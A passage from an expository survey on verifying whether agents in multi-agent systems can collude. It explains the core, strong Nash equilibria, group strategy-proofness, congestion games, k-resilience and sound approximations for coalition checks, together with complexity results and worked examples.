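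Unlike the set of Nash equilibria, the core is never empty. The proof starts with any profile. If the profile is not in the core, some coalition of losers has a strategy that wins whatever the others do. Its members then switch to that strategy and keep it. If the new profile is not in the core either, another coalition of losers can force a win. This coalition contains none of the earlier deviators, because their strategies still guarantee that they win. Each change therefore adds at least one agent to those with a guaranteed win, although agents without that guarantee may become losers. After at most as many changes as there are agents, the process ends with a profile in the core.

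Gutierrez and colleagues prove the following results for LTL goals:

| Question | One agent in the system | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Can coalition C force all its members' goals? | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Is a given profile in the core? | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Does some profile in the core satisfy φ (E-Core)? | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Does every profile in the core satisfy φ (A-Core)? | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
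| Is a given joint strategy a beneficial deviation for C? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The last question is easier because the coalition's strategy is part of the input. The verifier builds the coalition's machines into the game and searches for a path on which some member loses. For the other questions, the verifier must find a strategy that works against every response. Checking every coalition multiplies the time by an exponential factor, so a doubly exponential bound remains doubly exponential.

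Restricting the membership test to single agents would not make it easier. The hardness proof uses a profile under which agent 1 is the only loser, so the profile is in the core exactly when agent 1 alone cannot force its goal.

These results also depend on the system having finitely many states. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (Stan, Najib and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that exchange messages through an unbounded queue that randomly loses some of them. If goals and properties are LTL formulas that must hold with probability 1, E-Core and A-Core are undecidable. They become decidable if each agent's goal is only to reach or avoid certain states with probability 1, and the property is similarly simple.

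### What core membership guarantees

The core excludes some bad equilibria. In the earlier coordination game, one agent controls p, the other controls q, and both have the goal G(p ∧ q). Keeping both variables false forever is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not in the core because the two agents can win together and no other agents can stop them. Both agents win in every profile in the core.

Since the core takes coalitions into account, it might seem to be a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. Repeated matching pennies shows that it is not. In every round, two agents each show heads or tails at the same time. Agent 1 wins if the coins match in every round, and agent 2 wins if they differ at least once. By our own argument, every profile of this game is in the core:

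- Agent 1 cannot force a win alone, because agent 2 might show the opposite side in the first round.
- Agent 2 cannot force a win alone, because whatever strategy it fixes, agent 1 might happen to match it in every round.
- The two have no beneficial deviation together, because one of them is always winning already.

Yet none of these profiles is a Nash equilibrium. If the coins always match, agent 2 can win by showing the opposite side once. If they ever differ, agent 1 can win by running a copy of agent 2's machine and showing the same side every time. A verifier that tested only for core membership would approve every profile, although in each of them one agent could gain by changing strategy alone. (This assumes that agents do not randomise. If agent 2 tossed its coin in every round, the coins would eventually differ with probability 1.)

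Neither test implies the other, and a profile can pass both and still be open to collusion. Take the payment system that needs three presses, with an honest agent 3 that presses in every round. Let that be agent 3's goal, and let agents 1 and 2 want the release but both hold. This profile passes both tests:

- It is a Nash equilibrium, because if only one of agents 1 and 2 starts pressing, there are still only two presses.
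- It is in the core, because agents 1 and 2 cannot force a release if agent 3 holds.

But agents 1 and 2 can still trigger the release by both pressing. Neither test detects this, because the Nash test considers only one deviator at a time and the core excludes gains that depend on agent 3 not reacting. An honest program that follows fixed rules may well not react, so a verifier that relies on the core could overlook a realistic form of collusion.

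The strong Nash test does detect it, because losers who can force a win always have a profitable deviation. For the same reason, every strong Nash equilibrium is in the core. When the designer knows all the agents' programs, the strong Nash test gives the stronger guarantee and has lower complexity, since it is in PSPACE and testing core membership is 2EXPTIME-complete. The core is more useful when the outsiders' programs are unknown or likely to change, because the verifier needs to know only who loses.

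### Ruling out empty threats

The core can also count a response that would hurt the outsiders themselves. In the payment example, agent 3 could stop the release only by holding, and would then fail its own goal. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define a "strong core", in which only credible responses count. A response is credible if every agent that won under the original profile still wins. A coalition's deviation now counts if

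- all its members lose under the original profile,
- they all win if the others keep their present strategies, and
- they all still win after any credible response.

The payment profile is not in the strong core, because agent 3 has no credible way to stop the other two. If agent 3 instead had a goal that every run satisfies, it would lose nothing by holding, so its threat to hold would be credible. The profile would then be in the strong core, even if agent 3's program never holds. The strong core therefore still depends on what outsiders could do without loss, which may differ from what they will do.

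Membership in the strong core does not imply Nash equilibrium either. In repeated matching pennies, the original winner can always respond to the other agent's deviation and win again. Every profile is therefore in the strong core as well.

Gutierrez and colleagues found no ATL* formula for the strong core and used Strategy Logic instead. Testing whether a strategy profile belongs to the strong core remains 2EXPTIME-complete for two or more agents, but their algorithm for E-Core and A-Core takes triply exponential time. The strong core is never empty for two or three agents, but it can be empty for four. A computer search found an example in which each agent chooses once between two actions.

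Game theorists have proposed other variants of the core. In the β-core, the outsiders choose their punishment first and the coalition then picks its best reply. By our own argument, the β-core of repeated matching pennies is empty, because the loser can always win if it knows the other agent's strategy. In the γ-core, the outsiders split up and each responds in its own interest. Gutierrez and colleagues leave both variants for future work.

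### Average payoffs

Winning and losing are coarse measures for agents that care about costs, speed or income. In a mean-payoff game, each state s has a number w(s) for each agent, and the agent's payoff is the long-run average of these numbers. This average is defined as the lower limit of (1/n)·Σ_(t<n) w(s_t) as n grows, where s_t is the state at time t. A coalition's deviation is beneficial if it raises every member's average whatever the other agents do.

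*Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games* (Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two robots have to cooperate on each other's tasks. From a middle state, they move left if both choose "left" and right if both choose "right", and then return to the middle. Robot 1 earns 1 on each visit to the left, and robot 2 earns 1 on each visit to the right. If robot 1 always chooses "left" and robot 2 always chooses "right", they never leave the middle and both earn 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not in the core because the robots could alternate between the two tasks and earn an average of 1/4 each. To alternate, they have to remember which task they did last.

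With average payoffs, the core can be empty. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example with three agents, in which the system stays in its starting state or moves to one of three final states and remains there:

| State in which the system stays | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Agent 3's payoff | Pair that can force it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −1 | −1 | None |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
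| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 3 |

If the agents plan to stay at the start, all three can gain by leaving. If they plan to go to R, agents 2 and 3 both gain by forcing B instead. If the plan is B, agents 1 and 3 gain by forcing Y, and if it is Y, agents 1 and 2 gain by forcing R. With LTL goals, a coalition that can force a win has no reason to deviate again, but here a member of one successful coalition can always do better in another. This requires at least three agents, because the core of a two-agent game is never empty.

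Since the core may be empty, a verifier also has to ask whether any stable profile exists. Gutierrez and colleagues compare the complexity with that for Nash equilibrium, for explicit input and finite-state strategies:

| Question | Nash equilibrium | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Does a stable profile exist? | NP-complete | Σ₃P-complete |
| Does some stable profile satisfy a GR(1) formula? | NP-complete | Σ₃P-complete |
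| Does some stable profile satisfy an LTL formula? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The core question is whether there is a list of payoffs for all agents such that, for every coalition and any higher payoffs it might aim for, the outsiders have a response that keeps some member below its target. These are the three alternating choices of a Σ₃P problem. For Nash equilibrium, the punishment for each agent does not depend on which coalition deviates or what it aims for, so the question needs fewer alternations. When φ is an LTL formula, finding a run that satisfies it is already PSPACE-complete, so the core's extra alternations do not change the complexity class.

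Testing whether a given profile is in the core is coNP-complete if all strategies are memoryless and PSPACE-complete if they are finite-state machines. Finite-state machines make the test harder because they can together implement a binary counter, so a short description can produce an exponentially long run before anything repeats. The verifier has to work through that run to compute each agent's average payoff. Deciding whether the core contains any profile avoids this step, because an algorithm can guess the payoffs without constructing the strategies that produce them.

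## When checking one agent is enough

In some systems, checking single agents is enough to rule out collusion. This can be because one trusted agent is able to stop all the others, or because the agents cannot do one another favours worth returning.

### Checking the defender

Instead of asking whether the suspects can cause harm, a verifier can ask whether one trusted agent g can prevent it. If ⟨⟨g⟩⟩G ¬bad is true, no coalition A of the other agents can force the system into a bad state. The proof is by contradiction:

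1. Take a strategy for g whose outcomes never reach "bad", and suppose A has a joint strategy whose outcomes all reach it.
2. Let g and A follow these strategies, and let any remaining agents do anything.
3. The resulting run is an outcome of both strategies, so it both reaches "bad" and never reaches it, which is impossible.

In a system of 20 agents, one check on g therefore covers all 524,287 coalitions of the other 19.

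The check also rules out harm that the others could cause but not force. While g follows its strategy, no run reaches "bad", even if the others make a lucky guess, act at random or get unwitting help from an honest program. Checking only that the suspects cannot force "bad" does not rule out harm in any of these cases.

Private observations don't affect the proof. Agent g must use a uniform strategy, but the other agents face no such restriction. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023), for example, requires a strategy to succeed on every run consistent with it, whatever the other agents can see. The check therefore treats the others as if they shared all their observations and remembered everything. It is still a single-agent check, so it is decidable even if g has perfect recall, whereas directly checking whether two agents with perfect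 recall can force the harm is undecidable.

The guarantee depends on g following the strategy. In the payment system that needs three presses, agent 3 passes the check because it could hold in every round, even if its program presses in every round. A verifier who has g's program can instead build it into the model and search for a run that reaches "bad".

If the designer is unsure which agent to trust, it helps to have several that each pass the check alone. A coalition that can force harm must then include all of them, because any one left out could prevent it.

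A system can fail the check even when collusion is impossible. Suppose g guards the safe that locks after three wrong codes. The thief might guess the code, so g cannot guarantee that the safe stays shut, but the thief cannot guarantee opening it either. This can also happen when agents see everything but move at the same time, as in the carriage example. It cannot happen in turn-based systems with full information, so the check is also complete there.

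### Rules that make honesty the best policy

Many systems pick an outcome by applying a rule to the preferences that agents report. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is group strategy-proof if no coalition has a joint misreport that makes every member better off. Under a group strategy-proof rule, honest reporting is a strong Nash equilibrium whatever the agents' true preferences are.

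Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if agents may have any preferences and a rule has at least three possible outcomes, either one agent dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by lying. Useful strategy-proof rules therefore need some restriction on preferences.

One common restriction is that preferences are single-peaked. Suppose an odd number of agents choose a room temperature, and each likes temperatures less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. The rule picks the median of the reported favourites. To raise the median above its honest value m, more than half of the agents must report a temperature above m. But more than half have a favourite at or below m, so at least one of these agents must have lied, and the higher temperature makes that agent worse off. The same argument works for lowering the median, so no coalition can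 manipulate the rule.

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, give a general condition under which every strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof. Take any two outcomes y and z, and consider the agents that prefer y to z. We say that agent i covers agent j if every outcome that i likes no more than z is one that j likes less than y. The condition, called sequential inclusion, has two parts:

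- Of any two of these agents, at least one covers the other.
- There is no cycle in which each agent covers the next but the next does not cover it.

Both must hold for every pair of outcomes and every combination of preferences that the agents may have. To see why this is enough, suppose honest reports lead to z, and a coalition's joint lie leads to y, which all its members prefer:

1. By the condition, some member covers all the others. Let that member switch to its lie first.
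2. Because the rule is strategy-proof, this member likes the new outcome no more than z. The others therefore like the new outcome less than y.
3. Repeat this with the members that are still honest, using the new outcome in place of z.
4. The last honest member still prefers y to the current outcome, and its own lie produces y. It therefore gains by lying alone, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

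Single-peaked preferences meet the condition. If an agent prefers a temperature y to a higher temperature z, the temperatures it likes no more than z are those from z upwards and those at or below some cut-off lower than y. Among the agents that prefer y to z, the one with the lowest cut-off covers all the others.

The condition fails for some elections in which voters can choose several candidates. In an example from Barberà (2008), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions*, two voters consider candidates a and b, and one vote is enough to elect a candidate. The voters rank the possible results as follows:

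| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a | Nobody | Both | Only b |
| 2 | Only b | Nobody | Both | Only a |

Honest votes elect both candidates. If voter 1 alone withdraws its vote for a, only b wins, which is voter 1's worst result. But if both withdraw their votes, nobody wins, and both voters are better off. Neither voter covers the other, because each voter's least favourite result is the other's favourite.

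This deal is fragile because each voter would like to break it and elect its own candidate. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) gives an example of a stable deal. Three voters consider three candidates, and a candidate needs two votes. Each voter likes a different pair of candidates and dislikes the third, and all would rather elect nobody than all three. Honest votes elect all three. If the voters agree to vote for nobody, no single voter can elect anyone by breaking the agreement. The paper describes this as a transaction, in which each voter gives up candidates it likes in return for the others giving up one it dislikes.

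The number of possible outcomes also matters. Barberà reports that every strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof if there are at most three alternatives. If a rule can produce k outcomes and depends only on how agents rank those outcomes, checking coalitions of up to k − 2 agents is enough to establish that it is group strategy-proof. A rule with five outcomes therefore needs checking only for coalitions of up to three, even if there are 20 agents. No such limit applied to "all hold" in the payment system, where holding is best only if too few others press. Strategy-proofness is a stronger requirement than Nash equilibrium because an honest report must be best whatever the others report.

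### Sharing out private goods

In *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies* (2016), Barberà, Berga and Moreno extend their result to settings where each agent cares about what it receives. They find a common structure behind the equivalence in matching, division, cost sharing, house allocation and auctions.

The equivalence does not cover every rule that involves payments. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which charge each agent for the harm its report causes to others, are strategy-proof, but coalitions can manipulate them. Suppose a project is worth 40 each to agents 1 and 2 and imposes a cost of 60 on agent 3. With honest reports, the total is 20, so the project goes ahead. Without agent 1's report, the total would be −20 and the project would not go ahead, so agent 1 pays 20. Agent 2 pays 20 for the same reason, and each has a net gain of 20. If both report 70 instead, the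 project would still go ahead if either report were removed, so neither agent pays anything and each gains 40.

Agent 1's exaggeration changes agent 2's payment but not its own, and vice versa. Economists call a rule non-bossy if no agent can change what others receive without also changing what it receives. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) cites a theorem by Szilvia Pápai that, in house allocation, a rule is group strategy-proof exactly when it is strategy-proof and non-bossy. Group strategy-proofness here has a stronger meaning, which also excludes manipulations that help some members and hurt none. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that for a broader class of allocation problems, it is enough to check every pair of agents while holding the others' reports fixed.

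*Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems* (2015) points out that a group strategy-proof rule does not stop agents from misreporting and then trading what they receive. Agents may gain by doing this, so a verifier who expects such trades has to include them in the model.

Checking single agents is sometimes enough when a rule is also fair and efficient. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, studies how to divide a fixed total among agents with single-peaked preferences over their own shares, under limits that treat all agents alike. For two to six agents, Chen proves that only one strategy-proof rule is both efficient and symmetric. It starts from an equal split and moves agents towards their preferred shares as evenly as the limits allow. This rule is also group strategy-proof in the stronger sense. It is not known whether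 the result holds for seven or more agents.

A stricter test on single agents works for any preferences. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if a step-by-step procedure can carry it out so that, at the first point where an agent could depart from honest play, the worst result it could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best it could get by departing. An auction in which the price rises until only one bidder remains has this property. When the price reaches a bidder's true value, the bidder gets 0 by leaving and can never get more by staying.

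No coalition can manipulate such a rule. The first member to depart from honest play cannot gain, because whatever its partners do, its result will be no better than the worst it could get by playing honestly. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025), in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, prove the stronger result that honesty is also obviously best for coalitions under such a rule.

### Congestion games

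In a congestion game, agents choose resources such as servers or roads, and an agent's payoff from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that these games always have a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone later found conditions under which every such equilibrium is strong. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games*, restate the simplest case:

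- Each agent picks exactly one resource from a list, which may differ between agents.
- A resource's payoff never rises when more agents use it.

To prove that this is enough, suppose that some agents change resources together and all of them gain. If a resource ends up with more users, at least one of these agents has moved there. That agent gets no more than it would have got by moving there alone, which would not have been a gain. If no resource ends up with more users, each has as many as before. The agents have then only swapped places, so their total payoff is the same and they cannot all have gained.

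The result fails if payoffs can rise as more agents use the same facility. In an example by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose between a facility that costs 2 and one that costs 1, and they split the cost if they choose the same one. If both choose the expensive facility, each pays 1, and neither saves anything by switching alone. If they switch together, each pays 0.5. The payment system is similar, because an agent gains from pressing only if others press too.

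When agents use several resources at once, a Nash equilibrium may not be strong even if a resource's cost never falls as more agents use it. In an example of our own, two agents each make a two-leg journey, with a fast road and a slow road for each leg. A fast road costs each user 0 if one agent takes it and 2 if both do. A slow road always costs each user 3.

| Choices | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost |
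|---|---|---|
| Both take the fast road on both legs | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Agent 1 takes the slow road on leg 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Agent 1 also does so, and agent 2 takes the slow road on leg 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Neither agent gains by taking a slow road alone, but each saves 1 if they take turns. If there were only one leg, the agent that took the slow road would get nothing in return.

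Holzman and Law-Yone's general condition excludes this kind of exchange by ruling out "bad configurations". A bad configuration is a pair of resources x and y where one available choice includes both, another includes x but not y, and a third includes y but not x. The two fast roads form one. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Greediness and Equilibrium in Congestion Games*, credit Holzman and Law-Yone with proving that, when all agents have the same choices and payoffs fall with use, Nash and strong equilibria always coincide if there is no bad configuration, and differ for some payoffs if there is one. A program can test for bad configurations in polynomial time by going through all pairs of resources and all triples of choices.

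For journeys between the same two points, this condition describes the road networks that can be built from single roads by joining two networks side by side or by adding a single road before or after a network. *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games* (Holzman and Monderer, 2014) proves that every Nash equilibrium on such a network is strong, even if agents have different origins and destinations, provided that no road gets faster when more agents use it.

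These results apply when each agent chooses once, without randomising. Suppose one server gives a lone user 10 and two users 1 each, while another server gives nothing. If both agents use the first server, they are in a strong Nash equilibrium. But if they toss a coin to decide who uses it, each gets 5 on average, and taking turns over many rounds gives the same average. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that even a game with two agents and two choices each may have no profile that withstands deviations based on a shared coin toss.

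### Trading favours

In Spera's model of pooled capabilities, checking each agent separately is enough if every rule has only one input. A similar condition for payoffs, that no agent's payoff depends on the actions of two agents, might seem to rule out collusion too, because it apparently leaves agents nothing to coordinate.

This condition fails when two agents can trade favours. Suppose two programs review each other's code, and each can review strictly or approve everything. A program gets a payoff of 1 if the other approves everything and 0 if the other is strict. Each program's payoff then depends only on the other's action.

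Every profile in this game is a Nash equilibrium, because neither program can affect its own payoff. "Both strict" therefore passes the single-agent check. But if both switch to approving everything, each program's payoff rises from 0 to 1. The interaction graph used by Liu and colleagues has no connections here, because no two agents affect the same payoff.

The case differs from Spera's because each program can already do the harm alone. An ability check would find that agent 1 can force the approval of bad code. Agent 1 lacks a reason to do so, but agent 2 can supply one. Adding a small penalty for the favour doesn't prevent this. If a program loses 0.1 by approving everything, each program alone does better by being strict, but both still gain 0.9 by trading favours.

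By our own argument, single-agent checks are enough if the agents can be ordered so that each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of earlier agents. If a coalition deviates from a Nash equilibrium, consider its earliest member that changes its action. No earlier agent has changed its action, so this member's payoff is the same as if it had deviated alone, and it cannot gain. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore strong.

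A processing pipeline meets this condition if each program's payoff depends on its own work and on earlier stages but never on later ones. The guarantee no longer holds if a later program can reward an earlier one, because each can then affect the other's payoff.

### Combining separate guarantees

Single-agent checks can also establish what a coalition is able to do. In assume-guarantee verification, the verifier checks each agent against a simplified description of its surroundings instead of the whole system. Mikulski and colleagues use a rule with two requirements for each member i of a coalition:

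1. If i's surroundings behave as described, i has a strategy that achieves its own part of the goal, ψᵢ.
2. The agents around i do behave as described.

If both conditions hold for every member, the coalition can achieve all the parts together. The rule is sound for agents with or without memory. For agents with perfect recall, it replaces an undecidable question about the coalition with several single-agent questions, each of which can be answered in at most exponential time in the size of the agent and its description.

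The defender check also works for a team. If one trusted agent can keep payments below a limit and another can keep the audit log intact, together they can guarantee both. No coalition of the remaining agents can then force a violation of either requirement. As before, this holds only if the trusted agents follow their strategies.

The converse fails, because a coalition may have an ability that does not split into separate abilities of its members. Mikulski and colleagues give an example with two trains that share a tunnel, where a controller gives a green light to one train at a time. Together, the trains can ensure that each passes through the tunnel infinitely often by alternating, with each returning to the entrance only while the light is green for the other. Neither train can guarantee its own passage alone, because the other might stop in the tunnel or the controller might always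 favour the other train. No description of a train's surroundings solves this, since any accurate description has to allow for that behaviour.

A coalition may therefore still be able to achieve a goal that the verifier fails to split. Mikulski and colleagues also give a version of the rule that divides a coalition into smaller groups instead of single agents. This version is complete, but only because the verifier may put the entire coalition into one group, which saves no work.

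When a goal does split, checking it can take much less computation. In one experiment, factory robots had to keep their batteries from running out until at least one package reached storage. Mikulski and colleagues split this into one robot delivering a package and the others preserving their batteries. With three robots, two locations and two units of energy, the full model had about 550,000 states, and the search for a strategy ran out of time. The split version had about 27,000 states, and the search took less than 0.01 seconds.

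An earlier paper, *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022), reports similar savings for a single voter facing a coercer. The voter had to ensure that the coercer would punish it only if it voted for candidate 1. The full model with five voters had 6.4 million states, and the search did not finish within two hours. The search took less than 0.1 seconds on a model with a simplified coercer and no other voters. Neither method finished in time with seven voters.

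## Sound checks that avoid examining every coalition

If a system meets none of the conditions under which single-agent checks are enough, a verifier can still avoid checking every coalition. It can check only coalitions up to a certain size, but this relies on an assumption about the agents. It can also replace the suspects with stronger opponents that are easier to analyse, but it may then reject a safe system.

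### Limiting the size of coalitions

Suppose at most k agents can collude. To test a profile in which every agent has a definite action, the verifier needs to consider only joint deviations in which at most k agents change their action. There are C(n, j) ways to choose which j of the n agents change. If every agent has d actions, each of these j agents has d − 1 alternatives. The number of joint deviations is therefore

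Σ_(1≤j≤k) C(n, j)·(d − 1)ʲ.

For 20 agents, this gives:

| Largest coalition | Deviations with two actions each | Deviations with ten actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 |
| 2 | 210 | 15,570 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 846,630 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10²⁰ − 1 |

For any fixed k, the number grows only polynomially with n and d, so the test takes polynomial time if the payoffs are quick to compute. In contrast, the test for coalitions of every size is coNP-complete.

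Checking that no coalition of up to k agents can achieve an outcome takes even fewer cases. When agents see everything, a coalition can do whatever any smaller coalition within it can, so it is enough to check the coalitions of exactly k agents. In the payment system with 20 agents and a threshold of ten, that means checking 167,960 coalitions of nine instead of all 431,909 coalitions of up to nine.

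The guarantee holds only if no coalition exceeds the size limit. In that system, every coalition of nine passes and every coalition of ten fails. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, consider a size limit reasonable because large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate. But they also note that one player may hijack several nodes of a network, and each hijacked node counts towards the limit. If one supplier runs 12 of the 20 agents, checking coalitions of three gives little assurance.

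### Resilience and robustness

Abraham and colleagues use k-resilience in the strict sense introduced earlier as strong k-resilience. A profile σ is k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k agents, every joint strategy τ_C and every member i of C,

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, σ_−C).

A deviation therefore counts if even one member gains, because that member may control the others, threaten them or pay them.

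We argue that the verifier can use the same list of joint deviations for this definition, but it must also check whether agents that don't change their action gain. For example, if two programs review each other's code and one starts approving everything, the other gains without changing what it does. So a deviation by fewer than k agents counts if any agent in the system gains, while a deviation by exactly k agents counts only if at least one of those k gains.

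The stricter definition also covers randomised deviations. It considers each member's gain separately, so the averaging argument for single agents works for coalitions too.

Some agents may also malfunction or have goals the designer did not expect. Abraham and colleagues cite studies of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70% of users shared nothing and the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. They call a profile t-immune if no group of up to t agents can lower any other agent's payoff.

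A (k, t)-robust profile combines the two ideas. It is t-immune, and coalitions of up to k agents still have nothing to gain when up to t other agents behave arbitrarily. For separate groups C and T of these sizes, and any joint strategies φ_C and τ_T, the second condition is

uᵢ(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ uᵢ(σ_−(C∪T), φ_C, τ_T) for every i in C.

The 2006 paper's definition contains only this inequality, but the paper also equates t-immunity with (0, t)-robustness, which makes sense only if both conditions apply.

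We argue that in a payment system that needs m presses, "all hold" is (k, t)-robust for k ≥ 1 exactly when k + t < m. An agent that holds always gets 0, so nobody can hurt it. But t malfunctioning agents might press at the same moment as k colluders, so the two groups together must have fewer than m agents. If m is ten, the profile tolerates nine colluders and no malfunctioning agents, or five colluders and four malfunctioning agents.

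### Proving resilience by design

A designer can sometimes prove resilience for a whole protocol, which removes the need to test coalitions. Abraham and colleagues do this for secret sharing, where a dealer splits a secret into n shares so that any m of them reveal it. Everyone wants the secret, but a coalition might hold back its shares and try to learn the secret alone. The protocol uses a trusted mediator and works in rounds:

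1. The mediator sends each agent a new share. With probability α the new shares encode the real secret, and otherwise they encode a dummy value.
2. The agents send one another their new shares and reconstruct the value.
3. If the value is a dummy, they go on to the next round. If anyone held back a share, the others stop for good.

A coalition of fewer than m agents cannot tell beforehand whether a round is real, which happens with probability α. Suppose an agent gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 0 if nobody does, and at most 3 otherwise. Holding back a share then gives the agent at most 3α on average, so cooperating is at least as good when α is at most 1/3. At α = 1/3, the protocol takes three rounds on average.

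This one argument covers every coalition of fewer than m agents. If all n shares are needed, it covers every coalition except the whole group. Abraham and colleagues also show how the agents can replace the mediator with a joint computation, in some cases using cryptography. If up to t agents may malfunction, the condition k < m becomes k + t < m, because those agents might give their shares to the colluders.

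Many games have no such profile. Halpern notes that k-resilient equilibria do not exist in general for k above 1. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, state that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general. They also prove that, for a fixed coalition size, finding an approximate one can be PPAD-complete, like finding an approximate Nash equilibrium.

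That result requires payoffs to be concave in the joint choices of every group of the given size. Roughly, a compromise between two joint choices must never be worse than the average of the two. The payment system does not meet this condition. If two agents each press with probability 1/2 and the third holds, each of the two expects 0.25, which is less than 1, the average of their payoffs from both holding (0) and both pressing (2).

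### Giving the suspects more information than they have

When agents have private observations, even one coalition can be hard to check. The verifier can simplify the check by assuming that all the suspects see the whole state. Every uniform strategy is also available to agents that see everything, and it leads to the same runs. So if the suspects cannot force harm with full information, they cannot force it with their real observations either.

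This check takes linear time when given a full table of transitions. It also covers suspects with memory, because memory does not help agents that see everything to force F harm. The exact question is undecidable for two agents with memory and different observations, but for many systems this check can still prove that the agents cannot force harm.

One full-information check on all the suspects together covers every smaller coalition among them. This holds even under the subjective semantics, where a coalition can lose an ability when another agent joins. If a smaller coalition knows that its plan will work, the plan does work from the actual state, so the full group could carry it out with full information. In the alarm example, the full-information check detects the danger that the exact check on the pair missed. Like other inability checks, it assumes that everyone outside the group resists.

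The full-information check raises false alarms because it rejects every system that relies on a secret. For example, a thief that sees the whole state can read the code of a safe. A closer overestimate of the suspects' abilities lets them only pool their observations. This check is also sound, because the pool includes each member's own observations, and pooling makes it decidable for agents with memory. If the safe locks after three wrong codes and no suspect has seen the code, the suspects pass this check.

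Pooling can still cause a false alarm. Suppose agent 1 sees the first half of the code, agent 2 sees the second half, only agent 1 can reach the keypad, and the safe locks after one wrong code. The pair can open the safe if they pool what they see, but not if they cannot communicate. Whether to treat this alarm as false depends on how sure the designer is that the agents have no hidden channel.

For agents with memory, the pooled check can take exponential time, but it takes polynomial time if any one suspect can always narrow the current state down to a fixed number of possibilities. We infer this from Jamroga and Knapik's *Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones*, which proves that a single agent with memory can be checked in polynomial time under the same condition. Pooled suspects act like one agent that knows at least as much as the best-informed member, so they meet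 the condition if any member does.

Jamroga and Knapik also find that checking a single agent without memory takes polynomial time if the agent has only a fixed number of possible observations, such as the readings of a simple sensor. This result does not hold for coalitions under the objective semantics. In the team that replaced one memoryless agent, each member sees only whether it is its turn, but checking the team is still NP-hard.

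### Why underestimating the suspects is unsafe

A verifier might also save time by assuming that the suspects have less memory or information than they really do. If they can force harm even then, they can also force it with their actual abilities. If they cannot, the check is inconclusive, because their actual abilities might still be enough. For example, a thief can open the safe with 10,000 possible codes only if it remembers its failed attempts.

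| Assumption about the suspects | They cannot force harm | They can force harm |
|---|---|---|
| They know or remember more than they really do | The real suspects cannot either | Possibly a false alarm |
| They know or remember less than they really do | No conclusion | The danger is real |

Using both kinds of check can settle the question without an exact search. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) develops such a pair for agents without memory under the subjective semantics. The upper approximation checks whether every member knows that the coalition could succeed with full information. If the coalition could not succeed with full information, it cannot succeed with the information it actually has.

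The lower approximation took more work, because the ordinary backward algorithm can choose conflicting actions for states that look alike. The new method avoids such conflicts by adding whole groups of states at once:

1. Start with the states in which every member knows that the goal holds.
2. Divide the states into groups, where two states belong together if a chain of members' uncertainties connects them.
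3. Add a group if one uniform joint strategy leads from all its states into the set collected so far, without passing through any other states on the way.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing new can join the set.

The algorithm fixes the strategy for a group of states when the group joins the set. No later choice can conflict with that strategy, because states that look alike to any member of the coalition are in the same group. If the starting state joins the set, the coalition has the ability.

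The method can miss abilities because it requires a strategy to work from every state in the group, including states the coalition would never reach by following that strategy. Jamroga and colleagues found the method useless on two standard benchmarks for this reason. The players in those models forget their own earlier moves, so even one step before winning they have to allow for positions that could not have arisen.

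For a single agent, both approximations take linear time. For coalitions, the lower approximation can be NP-hard, because finding a joint strategy for a large group of states is a hard search problem. The upper approximation of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm still takes linear time for coalitions of any size, since it uses only full-information strategies. In the worst case, proving a coalition harmless with the upper approximation therefore takes much less computation than confirming that it is dangerous.

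### How well the approximations work

Jamroga and colleagues compared their approximations with exact checks by MCMAS, a widely used model checker for multi-agent systems. In one set of models, a coercer tries to make voters choose a particular candidate. In another, the declarer in simplified bridge tries to win the last few tricks. Every coalition in the experiments had one member.

| Question | States | Upper approximation | Lower approximation | Exact check |
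|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the coercer ensure that a voter obeys or is punished? (3 voters) | 3,375 | 0.03 s | 0.14 s | Unfinished after 48 hours |
| The same question with 4 voters | 50,625 | 0.77 s | 23 s | Unfinished after 48 hours |
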